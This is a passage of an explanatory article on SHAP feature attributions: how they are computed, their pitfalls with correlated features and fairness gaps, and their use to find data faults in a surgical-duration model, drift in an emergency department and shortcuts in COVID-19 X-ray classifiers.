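# Using SHAP attributions to find unwanted model behaviour and correct it in training

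## What SHAP values measure and how they are computed

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for dividing one output of a machine-learning model among the inputs that produced it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) based the method on a rule from cooperative game theory, which studies how players might share what they earn together. For a model that scores loan applications, SHAP gives each entry on an applicant's form, such as income or postcode, a number for how much it raised or lowered that applicant's score.

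Developers use SHAP values when a model makes decisions they do not want. Suppose a lender notices that its model rejects people from certain neighbourhoods who would have repaid. Its developers have to find which inputs drive the rejections and judge whether the model is wrong to depend on them. Attributions cannot settle the second question, because a postcode might carry real information about house prices or might stand in for ethnicity. The developers then change the data, the reward, or the loss function that training minimises, and test the new model. SHAP values help them find the inputs, and some methods also use the values in retraining.

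A *feature* is one input to a model, such as income, a word or a patch of an image, and an *attribution* is a number representing how much one feature contributed to one output. A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data, but not for the reason the developers want. A *proxy* is a feature that carries information about another feature, as marital status does about sex. A *behavioural test* checks what a model does, such as how accurate it is on new data, without relying on attributions.

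### The Shapley formula

Lloyd Shapley's rule, published in 1953, starts from a game in which any group S of players can earn a payoff v(S). Let the players enter one at a time. Each changes the payoff on entering, and the size of that change, the player's marginal contribution, generally depends on who is already there. The Shapley value of player i is its marginal contribution averaged over all orders of entry. With d players, and N for the full set of them,

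$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The term in brackets is the marginal contribution of i to the group S. The fraction in front is the share of the d! possible orders in which exactly the members of S enter before i.

In SHAP, the features are the players, and v(S) is the model's expected output given the features in S. This is the model's average output when no features are known and its actual output for this person when all of them are known.

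Take a lender whose score is 0.2 + 0.3I + 0.2P + 0.2IP, where I is 1 for a high income and P is 1 for a favoured postcode. The two features are independent, and each equals 1 for half the applicants. An applicant with I = P = 1 scores 0.9 against an average of 0.5, which leaves 0.4 to share out. An observer who knows only that I = 1 expects a score of 0.7, because the postcode could still go either way. An observer who knows only that P = 1 expects 0.65. With two features there are two orders of entry:

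| Order of entry | Income adds | Postcode adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then postcode | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 | 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 |
| Postcode, then income | 0.90 − 0.65 = 0.25 | 0.65 − 0.50 = 0.15 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 0.225 | 0.175 |

The two SHAP values sum to 0.4. If we measure each feature from its average, writing i = I − 0.5 and p = P − 0.5, the same score becomes 0.5 + 0.4i + 0.3p + 0.2ip. For this applicant, income alone contributes 0.2, postcode alone contributes 0.15, and the two together contribute the remaining 0.05. The Shapley value splits that 0.05 equally between the two features, which brings the postcode's value to 0.175. A developer who sees 0.175 next to the postcode cannot tell how much of it depends on the applicant's income.

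The joint part is small here. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) considers a model with only a joint part, the product of d independent features, each centred at zero. Each feature's attribution is then the output divided by d, regardless of that feature's value. SHAP values become less useful for deciding which feature to change as a model relies more on interactions.

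### What the uniqueness theorem settles

Other rules would also divide up the 0.4. Lundberg and Lee argued for this one by elimination. They considered every method that explains an output as a constant plus one number for each feature present. This class includes LIME, an earlier method that fits a simple linear model around a single prediction. Lundberg and Lee then required the method to have three properties.

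Local accuracy means that the attributions for one input sum to the model's output for that input minus its average output (other papers call this efficiency or completeness). Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets zero attribution, so it has no effect on a form where every field is filled in. Consistency means that if a feature's marginal contribution is at least as large in a second model as in the first, whatever other features are present, then its attribution in the second model must not be smaller.

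Consistency matters for repair because anyone who compares attributions before and after retraining a model relies on it. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) points out that the Saabas method, until then the only way to attribute single predictions of tree models, lacks this property, so a feature can gain influence while its attribution falls. Even with a consistent method, a lower attribution does not mean that the feature matters less in every context. Suppose retraining changes the postcode's contributions from 0.15 (entering first) and 0.20 (entering after income) to 0.05 and 0.25. Its SHAP value drops from 0.175 to 0.15, although the postcode now contributes more than before once income is known.

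The theorem that the Shapley value is the only method in the class with all three properties is false as stated, although the fix is small. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, gave a counterexample that always adds features in the same fixed order instead of averaging over orders. This method has all three properties but differs from the Shapley value. Van Batenburg (2025), in the thesis *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, gives an example with two interchangeable features that contribute 1 each alone and 3 together. The fixed order gives them 2 and 1, while the Shapley value gives them 1.5 each. Lundberg and Lee had dropped a fourth condition, symmetry (features with equal contributions get equal attributions), because they believed consistency implied it. Van Batenburg proved uniqueness after restoring symmetry and restricting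 both conditions to the features present in the input. Van Batenburg also found that the weights printed in the original theorem violate local accuracy; the formula above has the correct weights.

A bigger problem for anyone repairing a model is that the theorem assumes somebody has already chosen the payoff v(S). Sundararajan and Najmi list published methods that all compute "the" Shapley value from different payoffs and get very different results, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". That seems too strong, since the theorem does determine the division once the payoff is fixed. Still, the attributions depend largely on the payoff, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call often the most consequential modelling choice.

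Part of that choice is which output to explain. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that attributions can change sign, and the top feature can change, depending on whether one explains a model's probability, its log-odds or the accept-or-reject decision. The loan score shows how easily this happens. If the lender approves at 0.6 or above, only applicants with I = P = 1 get a loan, and with approval as the payoff income and postcode receive 0.375 each. If the lender approves at 0.45 or above, everyone with a high income gets a loan; income receives 0.5 and the postcode 0. The attributions of the score stay at 0.225 and 0.175 throughout. (A developer can also take the model's error on a case as the payoff, which suits a search for faulty data.)

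Lundberg and Lee also checked their rule against people's intuitions. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to assign credit among the inputs of simple models. One model gave a sickness score of 5 to a patient with only fever or only cough, 2 to a patient with both and 0 to a patient with neither. The answers agreed better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks. The samples were 30 and 52 people, and the experiment measured how people prefer to share credit in a toy problem, not whether SHAP values help anyone fix a model.

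### Two ways to treat a feature as unknown

In the loan example, income and postcode were independent. Real features are usually correlated, and then the expected output depends on the method used to fill in the unknown features.

Under the *independent* treatment, the software holds the known features at the applicant's values and fills in the others from background data, such as a sample of the training set, regardless of the known values. Under the *conditional* treatment, it fills in only values that are consistent with the known ones. Some papers call the independent treatment interventional or marginal and the conditional one observational. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional expectations but mostly computed them with independent draws as an approximation, and much of the later confusion began with this difference.

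Now suppose the score is 0.2 + 0.6I and P always equals I. The model does not use the postcode. An applicant with I = P = 1 scores 0.8, and the average score is 0.5, so the applicant's SHAP values must sum to 0.3.

With independent draws, learning that P = 1 reveals nothing about income, so the expected score stays at 0.5. Learning that I = 1 raises it to 0.8. Income therefore gets a SHAP value of 0.3 and the postcode gets 0. With conditional draws, learning either P = 1 or I = 1 raises the expected score to 0.8, and learning the other adds nothing. The feature that enters first is credited with the whole 0.3, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.15.

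Both answers are correct, but they serve different purposes. The independent answer shows which inputs affect the model's output. It gives the postcode a value of zero, and deleting or scrambling the postcode would change no decision. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue on causal grounds that this is the right way to define dropping a feature, and that later attempts to improve SHAP with better conditional estimates were misguided.

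In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues compared the two treatments on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They trained a logistic regression to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value under each treatment. Then they set up to ten features, in ranked order, to their average values. The predicted risk fell far more when they followed the independent ranking. This result was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's independent SHAP value is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the model's output drops when the feature is set to its average. The same property makes the independent treatment suitable for repair, since it identifies inputs that change the output when they are changed.

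Conditional SHAP values show which features carry information about a model's decision, whether or not the model takes those features as inputs. In the same paper, Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 people in a US health survey from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. Conditional SHAP values still gave body mass index some credit because it correlates with the features the model used. Chen and colleagues suggest using this to detect when a model implicitly depends on a sensitive feature its developers excluded, and they add that a plain correlation analysis can also find inputs that stand in for the excluded feature.

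They also describe a case where the model itself is not of interest. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional SHAP values recovered more of the 40 than independent SHAP values did, because the fitted model used only a few genes from each correlated group. Credit should spread across correlated inputs for a biologist looking for genes to test, but not for a developer deciding which input to remove.

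Misreading conditional SHAP values can lead someone to correct the wrong part of a model. Sundararajan and Najmi imagine an auditor who requires that a model not use a certain feature, and a model that meets this requirement but still gives the feature a large conditional attribution. In their example, a linear model of diabetes progression ignored seven of its ten features, yet conditional SHAP credited those seven. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that when SHAP spreads credit over a protected attribute and its proxies, such as race and postcode, the attributions can accurately reflect the correlations but still mislead people about the source of the discrimination.

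The zero from the independent treatment can be just as misleading. Suppose P records membership of a protected group instead of a postcode. The model still never reads P, and P's independent SHAP value is still 0, but every member of one group scores 0.8 and every member of the other scores 0.2. P's attribution doesn't show this difference, because all of the credit goes to income, the proxy.

Another weakness of independent draws is that they create applicants who do not exist. In the example, no applicant has a high income and the unfavoured postcode, yet the software has the model score such applicants. Changing the score to 0.2 + 0.6I − 0.4I(1 − P) leaves every real applicant's score the same but lowers the score of the impossible applicant with I = 1 and P = 0 from 0.8 to 0.4. This moves the independent SHAP values from 0.3 and 0 to 0.2 and 0.1, even though training data never constrained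 the model at that point. Sarpong and Commey report that the statisticians Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional treatment for this reason. People reading the results may not notice the problem. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of Shapley variants, analysts gave the highest marks for clarity to a version that draws every unknown feature separately, which produces even more impossible inputs.

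Conditional values are also hard to estimate. The obvious method is to average the model's output over the training examples that match the applicant on the known features. With continuous features such as exact income, often only the applicant matches. Sundararajan and Najmi show that the first feature to enter then gets all the credit in every order, so after averaging over the orders, all features get identical attributions regardless of the model. Smoothing helps, but the amount of smoothing is an arbitrary choice.

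On balance, the independent treatment seems the better guide to which input to change, as long as a SHAP value of zero isn't taken as proof of fairness. The conditional treatment is more useful for finding proxies, but any feature found this way still has to be checked to see whether the model uses it at all.

### Estimating the values

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, counted 24 algorithms and sorted them by how they remove a feature's information, discussed above, and how they avoid computing the full sum. The full sum is too large to compute for most models because it covers all 2^d groups of d features, and each group requires averaging the model's output over the background data. With 20 features there are more than a million groups, so with 100 background examples, explaining one decision takes about 100 million runs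 of the model.

KernelSHAP works with any model, because it needs only inputs and outputs. It turns the sum into a regression. The software picks groups S of features, computes v(S) for each, and finds the numbers that minimise

$$\sum_{S}\pi(S)\Bigl(v(S)-\phi_0-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2,\qquad \pi(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

The weight π(S) is the Shapley kernel. It is infinite for the empty group and the full group, so in practice the regression is constrained to make φ₀ equal the average output and the attributions sum to the difference between the actual output and the average. Among the other groups, very small and very large ones get the most weight. With ten features, a group of one has weight 0.1 and a group of five has weight of about 0.0014. We can use small groups to measure what a feature does nearly alone, and large groups to measure what it adds when almost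 all the other features are known. Lundberg and Lee proved that with this weighting the regression coefficients are the Shapley values.

In the first loan example, the only groups with finite weight are income alone and postcode alone, at ½ each. Without the constraint, the regression would give 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 for income and 0.65 − 0.50 = 0.15 for postcode. The constraint requires a total of 0.40, which is 0.05 more than the sum of these values. Because the weights are equal, the regression adds 0.025 to each, giving 0.225 and 0.175, the same values as before.

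With many features, KernelSHAP samples only a small fraction of the possible feature groups, so its output is an estimate that varies from run to run. In tests on two decision trees, Lundberg and Lee found that it needed fewer model evaluations to reach the same accuracy than sampling the orders in which features are added. The standard version draws values for absent features independently of the present ones, so it can evaluate the model on unrealistic inputs.

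Faster methods exploit the structure of a particular kind of model. TreeSHAP computes exact values for ensembles of decision trees, as *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes. Sarpong and Commey give its running time as proportional to TLD² for T trees with L leaves each and depth D, which is on the order of 80,000 steps for 100 trees with 32 leaves each and depth 5. The values are exact only for the chosen payoff, and the software offers two. One treats features as independent. The other estimates conditional expectations from how the training examples flowed through the tree's branches, and the distribution this implies may not match the real one. The two payoffs give different results whenever features are correlated.

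DeepSHAP computes SHAP values for small components of a neural network and passes them backwards through the network by a chain rule, which avoids rerunning the network for many groups of features. To do this, it assumes that the features are independent and treats the network as roughly linear. Sundararajan and Najmi object that the attributions depend on how the function is implemented. For example, take the product of three features that all equal 1, with a baseline of 0. Multiplying the first two features first gives attributions of ¼, ¼ and ½, while multiplying the last two first gives ½, ¼ and ¼. The true Shapley values are ⅓ each.

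Gradient-based estimators need a model with usable derivatives. GradientSHAP (essentially the same formula as expected gradients) picks a background example and a random point on the straight line between it and the input. It multiplies each feature's slope at that point by the feature's change from background to input, then averages over many such picks. Each pick takes one gradient computation, instead of a model run for every group of features. The average approaches a continuous relative of the Shapley value, which can differ from the Shapley value itself. For the cube of the sum of two features with values 5 and 1 and a baseline of zero, Sundararajan and Najmi calculate attributions of 180 and 36 with the gradient method and 170 and 46 with the Shapley formula.

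### From single decisions to a ranking

A SHAP value belongs to one decision. To learn what a model relies on in general, developers compute SHAP values for many people and average their absolute sizes. For the first loan score, the four kinds of applicant are equally common:

| Applicant | Score | Income | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| I = 1, P = 1 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.175 |
| I = 1, P = 0 | 0.5 | 0.175 | −0.175 |
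| I = 0, P = 1 | 0.4 | −0.225 | 0.125 |
| I = 0, P = 0 | 0.2 | −0.175 | −0.125 |
| Average absolute size | | 0.200 | 0.150 |

Income ranks above postcode by average absolute SHAP value. The absolute values are necessary because the signed values cancel to zero over the population. But averaging can hide large effects on a few people, which may be what a repair most needs to address. A feature that moves the score by 0.5 for one applicant in a hundred, and not at all for the rest, has an average of 0.005 and ranks at the bottom. Lundberg's software can plot a separate dot for each person, which makes such cases visible.

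Rankings are least stable among correlated features. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, describe the Rashomon effect, in which many models can predict almost equally well while relying on different features. For example, when P always equals I, the scores 0.2 + 0.6I and 0.2 + 0.6P agree on every real applicant, but independent SHAP values rank income first for the first model and the postcode first for the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves more generally that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear. In its simulations, one pair of correlated features whose effects differed by 0.10 still switched order at rates of 0.479 and 0.337 under the two SHAP settings compared, the first close to the 0.5 expected by chance. If a suspicious feature drops in the ranking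 after retraining, the model may have moved its weight to a near-copy.

### Two measures of unequal outcomes

Attributions describe inputs. Whether a lender treats two groups differently in its decisions is a separate question, and two simple gaps serve as behavioural tests for it. The *demographic parity difference* (some papers call it statistical parity difference) is the gap between two groups in the rate of favourable decisions. The *equal opportunity difference* is the same gap, counted only among people whose true outcome is favourable, here those who would repay. In symbols, with Ŷ = 1 for an approval, Y = 1 for someone who would repay, and A and B for the groups:

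$$\text{DPD}=P(\hat Y=1\mid A)-P(\hat Y=1\mid B),$$

$$\text{EOD}=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,A)-P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,B).$$

Demographic parity difference and equal opportunity difference can disagree. Suppose a lender approves 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 35 of 100 from group B, so the demographic parity difference is 0.15. Suppose also that 60 applicants in A would repay and 45 of them get a loan, while 40 in B would repay and 30 of them get one. The lender then approves 75% of the applicants who would repay in each group, so the equal opportunity difference is zero. Whether the 0.15 is a fault depends on which standard we hold the lender to and on why fewer applicants in B would repay.

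Neither gap can be determined from the score's SHAP values alone. Suppose, in the first loan example, that everyone in group A lives in the favoured postcode, everyone in group B lives in the other one, and both groups have the same income distribution. At a cut-off of 0.6, the lender approves half of A and nobody in B, so the demographic parity difference is 0.5. At a cut-off of 0.45, it approves half of each group, so the difference is zero. The average absolute size of the postcode's SHAP values is 0.15 in both cases.

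Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a model that favours a group through one feature and penalises it through another, so the gap in approval rates is zero even though individuals are treated differently. To detect this, the thesis proposes training a second model to predict a person's group from the SHAP values of the first model's decision. If the second model does better than chance, the first model treats the groups differently. Ferrara also warns about small samples. In a subgroup of a few dozen people, an apparent gap is often noise, and so is an apparent improvement after retraining.

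## A hospital model whose data faults were found with SHAP

Hospitals plan their operating rooms around how long each procedure will take, and a model trained on past records can help predict this. But the records keep changing after training. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues trained such a model in *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees* (2020), the journal version of *Explainable AI for Trees*, and then used SHAP to look for problems in later data. They divided the model's errors, instead of its predictions, among the features.

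### Dividing up an error

To explain a model's error, we replace the expected output in the Shapley formula with the expected loss:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[L\bigl(y,\;f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr)\bigr].$$

Here f is the model, y is the true outcome and L is the loss, such as the squared error. The known features of this case are in x_S, and the remaining features come from background data. A feature with a negative attribution brought the prediction closer to the truth, while one with a positive attribution made it worse.

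Suppose a model predicts one hour for any procedure, plus one hour for general anaesthesia, plus two hours if the record gives room 6, where surgeons do the longer operations. All other procedures take place in room 13. In the background data, each feature applies independently to half the procedures. A patient under general anaesthesia in room 6 has a procedure that takes four hours. If neither feature is known, the prediction is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4 hours, with squared errors of 9, 4, 1 and 0, so the expected loss is 3.5. Knowing only about the anaesthesia lowers it to 2, knowing only the room lowers it to 0.5, and knowing both lowers it to 0. Averaging each feature's effect over the two orders in which the features can be revealed gives SHAP attributions for the loss of −1.0 for anaesthesia and −2.5 for the room.

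The table compares this patient with a second patient, whose two-hour procedure took place in room 13, although the record says room 6. All three rows are for general anaesthesia.

| Record | Predicted hours | Actual hours | Squared error | Output attributions (anaesthesia, room) | Loss attributions (anaesthesia, room) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room 6, correct | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.5, 1.0 | −1.0, −2.5 |
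| Room 6, wrong | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.5, 1.0 | 1.0, 1.5 |
| Second patient, room corrected to 13 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.5, −1.0 | 0, −1.5 |

The first two rows have the same output attributions because the model received the same inputs. They differ only in the true duration. Loss attributions depend on that duration, so they can't be computed until the outcome is known. A hospital knows how long a procedure took as soon as the patient leaves the room, but a lender may wait years to learn whether a loan will be repaid.

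The starting point, or baseline, also depends on the outcome. With nothing known, the expected loss is 3.5 for a four-hour procedure and 1.5 for a two-hour one. *Explaining the Loss of a Tree Model*, in SHAP's documentation, therefore uses a separate baseline for each label. In its example, which predicts people's incomes from census data, the baseline and attributions add up to each person's loss to within a millionth. The software can explain a model's loss only with the independent treatment of unknown features.

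In the second row, anaesthesia gets a loss attribution of 1.0 even though the hospital recorded it correctly. The wrong room code had pushed the prediction too high, so any other feature that raised the prediction also gets a positive loss attribution. Developers can use positive loss attributions to decide which features to check, but some of those features may have been recorded correctly.

### Three problems in the hospital records

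The data covered 147,000 procedures from three hospital record systems, with 2,185 features for each procedure. The methods of *Explainable AI for Trees* define the outcome as time in the room, though the journal version loosely calls it the length of a hospital stay. The model, an ensemble of decision trees, explained 67% of the variation in duration, compared with 63% for a neural network and 60% for a linear model.

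Lundberg and colleagues trained a model on the first year of records and treated the next three years as a simulated deployment. They used TreeSHAP to attribute the model's loss on each procedure to its input features, then plotted each feature's loss attributions over time.

The researchers deliberately introduced one of the three problems. Partway through the simulated deployment, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 to imitate a common kind of bug in the software that prepares a model's inputs. The swap was not visible in the overall error, averaged over the nearest 1,000 procedures, but the loss attributions for "in room 6" changed abruptly when it happened.

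The researchers had not introduced the problem with general anaesthesia themselves. Shortly after the simulated deployment began, the loss attributions for that feature spiked. They traced the spike to a broken link at one hospital, which had left the anaesthesia field blank for a time without anyone noticing. This is better evidence for the method than the room swap, where they knew which curve to check.

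The third problem developed gradually and involved atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can be treated with ablation, in which doctors destroy small areas of heart tissue. In the training year and for a while afterwards, the atrial fibrillation feature lowered the model's loss. The benefit shrank over the following years until the feature made predictions worse. The records were correct, but ablations had become quicker as technology and staffing changed, and the model still predicted the old durations. A t-test on the trend gave a p-value of 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁹, which is the probability of a shift at least this large if nothing had changed.

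With 2,185 features, some curves will look alarming by chance. If an alert is triggered whenever a curve moves three standard errors from its usual level, about six curves will trigger one at any given time even when nothing is wrong. The atrial fibrillation result remains highly significant after correction for the number of features, since multiplying its p-value by 2,185 still gives about 10⁻¹⁵. It is harder to judge how many false leads a hospital would have to investigate before finding something like the anaesthesia fault.

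### Why the overall error hid them

Suppose a fault adds 0.20 to the loss in 3% of cases. The average loss rises by 0.03 × 0.20 = 0.006. If the loss per case has a standard deviation of 1, an average over 1,000 cases has a standard error of about 0.032, around five times the size of the rise. For the rise to equal two standard errors, we would have to average over about 110,000 cases, roughly three quarters of the procedures in the hospital data.

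One feature's loss attributions vary much less than the total loss, because the total also includes everything the model cannot predict about a procedure. If their standard deviation is 0.05, the standard error over the same 1,000 cases is 0.0016. The mean attribution rises by 0.006, or nearly four standard errors, if the whole 0.20 is attributed to the faulty feature. If only three quarters of it is, as in the room example, the rise is still almost three standard errors. In a plot of the individual cases, the full 0.20 would move each of the 30 affected points by about four standard deviations.

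Input checks can also miss a fault like the room swap. If rooms 6 and 13 are about equally busy, swapping their labels hardly changes the share of procedures in each. A field that suddenly goes blank is much easier to catch. Counting the missing values at each hospital would probably have found the anaesthesia fault without using SHAP or waiting for outcomes. Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019), in *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, argue for this sort of monitoring because errors in the input data can cancel out the gains from a better algorithm.

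### Repairing the feed or the model

The room swap and the blank anaesthesia field are faults in the data feed, because the records no longer describe the procedure correctly but the model would still predict well from correct ones. The atrial fibrillation problem is a fault in the model, because the inputs are right but what the model learned is out of date. One way to tell the two kinds of fault apart is to correct some records by hand and run them through the unchanged model. In the last row of the table, correcting the room reduces the error from 4 to 0, so the fault was in the feed.

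*A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a fault of each kind in deployed models. At Clalit, an Israeli health organisation, a new test kit for the enzyme LDH shifted one input of a model that predicted hospitalisation. Staff noticed the shift by monitoring the inputs and traced it to the kit. In intensive care, a model called BEACON gave lower risk scores as a patient's last lactate test got older, apparently because it had partly learned to treat a recent test order as a sign that clinicians were worried. The lactate records were accurate, but clinicians could be falsely reassured by a score that fell only because the test was old.

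Each fault in the procedure model needs a different repair. Someone has to correct the code that labels the swapped rooms, but the model can stay as it is. The hospital has to restore the link for the anaesthesia field and fill in the missing entries, or keep the affected procedures out of any later training set. Only the atrial fibrillation problem requires retraining on recent data.

Loss attributions don't show which of these repairs is right. If the hospital had actually moved its long operations from room 6 to room 13, the room-6 curve would have jumped just as it did after the swap, and retraining would have been correct. Somebody has to check the records against another source, such as the surgeons' schedules, to tell a real move from a data fault.

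If the data feed is faulty, retraining teaches the model the fault. In the earlier example, procedures under general anaesthesia take four hours in room 6 and two in room 13. If developers retrain only on records with swapped room labels, the new model learns to predict two hours for room 6 and four for room 13. It predicts well while the labels stay swapped, and a test on fresh data from the same feed would show the error falling. Once someone corrects the labels, these predictions are all wrong by two hours. If half the training records have swapped labels, the model learns to predict three hours for both rooms and is wrong by an hour both before and after the correction.

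Blank anaesthesia fields do similar damage if the software treats a blank as "no general anaesthesia". The retrained model would learn that procedures without general anaesthesia sometimes take as long as those with it. Once the link works again, the model would overestimate the duration of procedures without general anaesthesia.

Lundberg and colleagues did not carry out any of these repairs. Neither version of the paper reports a retrained model or measures whether predictions improved. The true durations showed that the model was doing badly, and the researchers then worked out why, so the experiment is good evidence that loss attributions can find faults. It does not show how much accuracy a hospital would gain by acting on them. *DriftGuard* (2026), a supply-chain forecasting system, goes further by using changes in SHAP values to choose a remedy.

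### Drift in an emergency department

Many monitoring systems instead track attributions of the model's output, which they can compute before outcomes are known. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021) describes a commercial tool that compares features' SHAP rankings and scores on new data with those from training, since differences can be an early sign that accuracy may be falling.

Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, tried this approach at the emergency department of Southampton General Hospital in England. Their model predicted at triage whether a patient would be admitted. They trained it on 40,309 attendances from 2019, then tested it on 37,367 later attendances before the first national lockdown and 4,726 in the weeks after it began. The model's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen admitted patient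 above a randomly chosen discharged one, fell from 0.856 before the lockdown to 0.826 after it began.

A larger share of patients needed admission during the pandemic, which raised SHAP values overall. The researchers therefore rescaled the absolute values for each patient to sum to one and tracked each feature's average share by week. Respiration rate and mode of arrival gained importance, while the recorded complaint lost it. Each change had a plausible cause. Staff were recording vital signs for more patients, and fewer people with minor injuries were walking in. The hospital's software also had no COVID-19 category at first, so staff entered vague complaints such as "unwell adult".

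Some of these shifts appeared in March 2020, before the weekly AUROC had clearly dropped, which is the main argument for watching output attributions. But respiration rate had also peaked the previous December, probably because of flu, and the model's performance stayed stable then. A shift in output attributions shows that the model is using its inputs differently, but not whether it is making more mistakes.

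The opposite failure is more worrying. Output attributions depend only on the model and its inputs, so if ablations get quicker while the patients stay the same, the SHAP values for atrial fibrillation do not change. Duckworth and colleagues suggest that if performance falls while the SHAP values hold steady, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. They acknowledge that their method cannot formally detect such a change, and drawing that inference still requires knowing the true outcomes.

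Output attributions can also stay steady when the inputs do change. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, added artificial noise to several datasets, including COMPAS, which records criminal defendants and whether they reoffended, and found that false positive rates could rise sharply for protected groups while the TreeSHAP rankings barely changed. Their measure may explain part of this stability, because it compares lists of the top-ranked features, and a feature's SHAP values can grow a lot without changing its rank. Still, a developer who watched only such a list would have missed the rise in false positives.

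*Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (Decker, Thon and Koebler, 2024) estimates how much a shift in the inputs has changed a model's performance and uses Shapley values to divide that estimate among the features. This comes closer to what developers care about, but the method is designed for shifts in the inputs, whereas the ablation problem was a change in what the inputs meant.

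Duckworth and colleagues recommend using SHAP values to decide when to retrain a model, but they do not report a retrained model either. The timing of retraining would have mattered in Southampton. A model retrained in the first weeks of the pandemic would have learned to treat "unwell adult" partly as a code for COVID-19, and that association would have been outdated as soon as the hospital added the missing category.

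## Image classifiers and the limits of detection

The faulty anaesthesia field in the surgical records had a name, so the researchers who saw its attributions jump knew what to check. The attributions for an image belong to unnamed pixels and form a heat map, usually called a saliency map. An inspector has to work out what the bright areas depict and whether the model should depend on them, and can miss a shortcut at either step.

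### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

In 2020 several research groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) suspected that the training data had made the task too easy. The groups had taken X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and X-rays of other people from another. Hospitals differ in how they position patients and in how they print the letter marking the body's left or right side. A network could learn to recognise the collection instead of the disease and still classify the X-rays correctly.

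To test this, DeGrave and colleagues trained networks in the same way. Their positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays of 262 patients, gathered from scientific papers and websites. Their negative images came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from one US hospital. The networks did very well on new images from these two collections but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Performance was measured by AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing, so "half" presumably means half of the margin above 0.5.

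The researchers checked other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks, which might have learned fewer shortcuts, had the same drop. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some "positive" patients might have had nothing visible in their lungs. The drop remained when the researchers counted as positive only X-rays in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

They also trained new networks on the Spanish X-rays, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative images came from the same region and the same research team had published both. But these networks also did well on new images from their own collections and poorly on images from the others. The Spanish negatives came from a single hospital and the positives from several, at different times, which apparently left enough of a difference for the networks to learn from.

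DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps with expected gradients, which is essentially GradientSHAP, to see what the networks had learned. Some maps highlighted the lungs, as a radiologist would hope, but many highlighted the left and right markers, arrows drawn on the image, the image edges, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. In one positive X-ray, the brightest areas were the bottom corners. The researchers judged these regions suspect because radiologists do not routinely use them to look for COVID-19.

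The researchers also tested the highlighted regions by editing the X-rays. They swapped the side markers between one positive and one negative image and ran the network again. The log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, multiplying the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive image, dividing the odds by about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Judging by the p-values, no random patch lowered the positive image's score as much, and about four raised the negative image's score more. In another negative X-ray, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tend to appear in positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700. These tests confirm that the highlighted regions affected the output, but single examples can't show how much of the networks' accuracy depended on markers or shoulders.

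The researchers also looked for differences that saliency maps might miss by training generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The networks changed the opacity of the lungs, which is a real sign of disease, but they also added or removed markers and altered the image borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the class the networks were imitating.

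DeGrave and colleagues also found that a test at a new hospital can miss a shortcut. Networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, in both the US and the Spanish images. If COVID-19 was more common among men in both places, a network that inferred sex would score better in both without detecting any disease. This is a good reason not to rely on external accuracy alone, but a saliency map may not reveal the shortcut either, because it shows which pixels matter and not what the network infers from them.

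### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

Nobody can check the COVID-19 networks' saliency maps against a right answer, because nobody knows exactly what the networks relied on. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by adding a known shortcut to the training data. They pasted every bird onto a sky background and every dog onto a bamboo forest. A network trained on these pictures classified the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy, so it had learned to use them.

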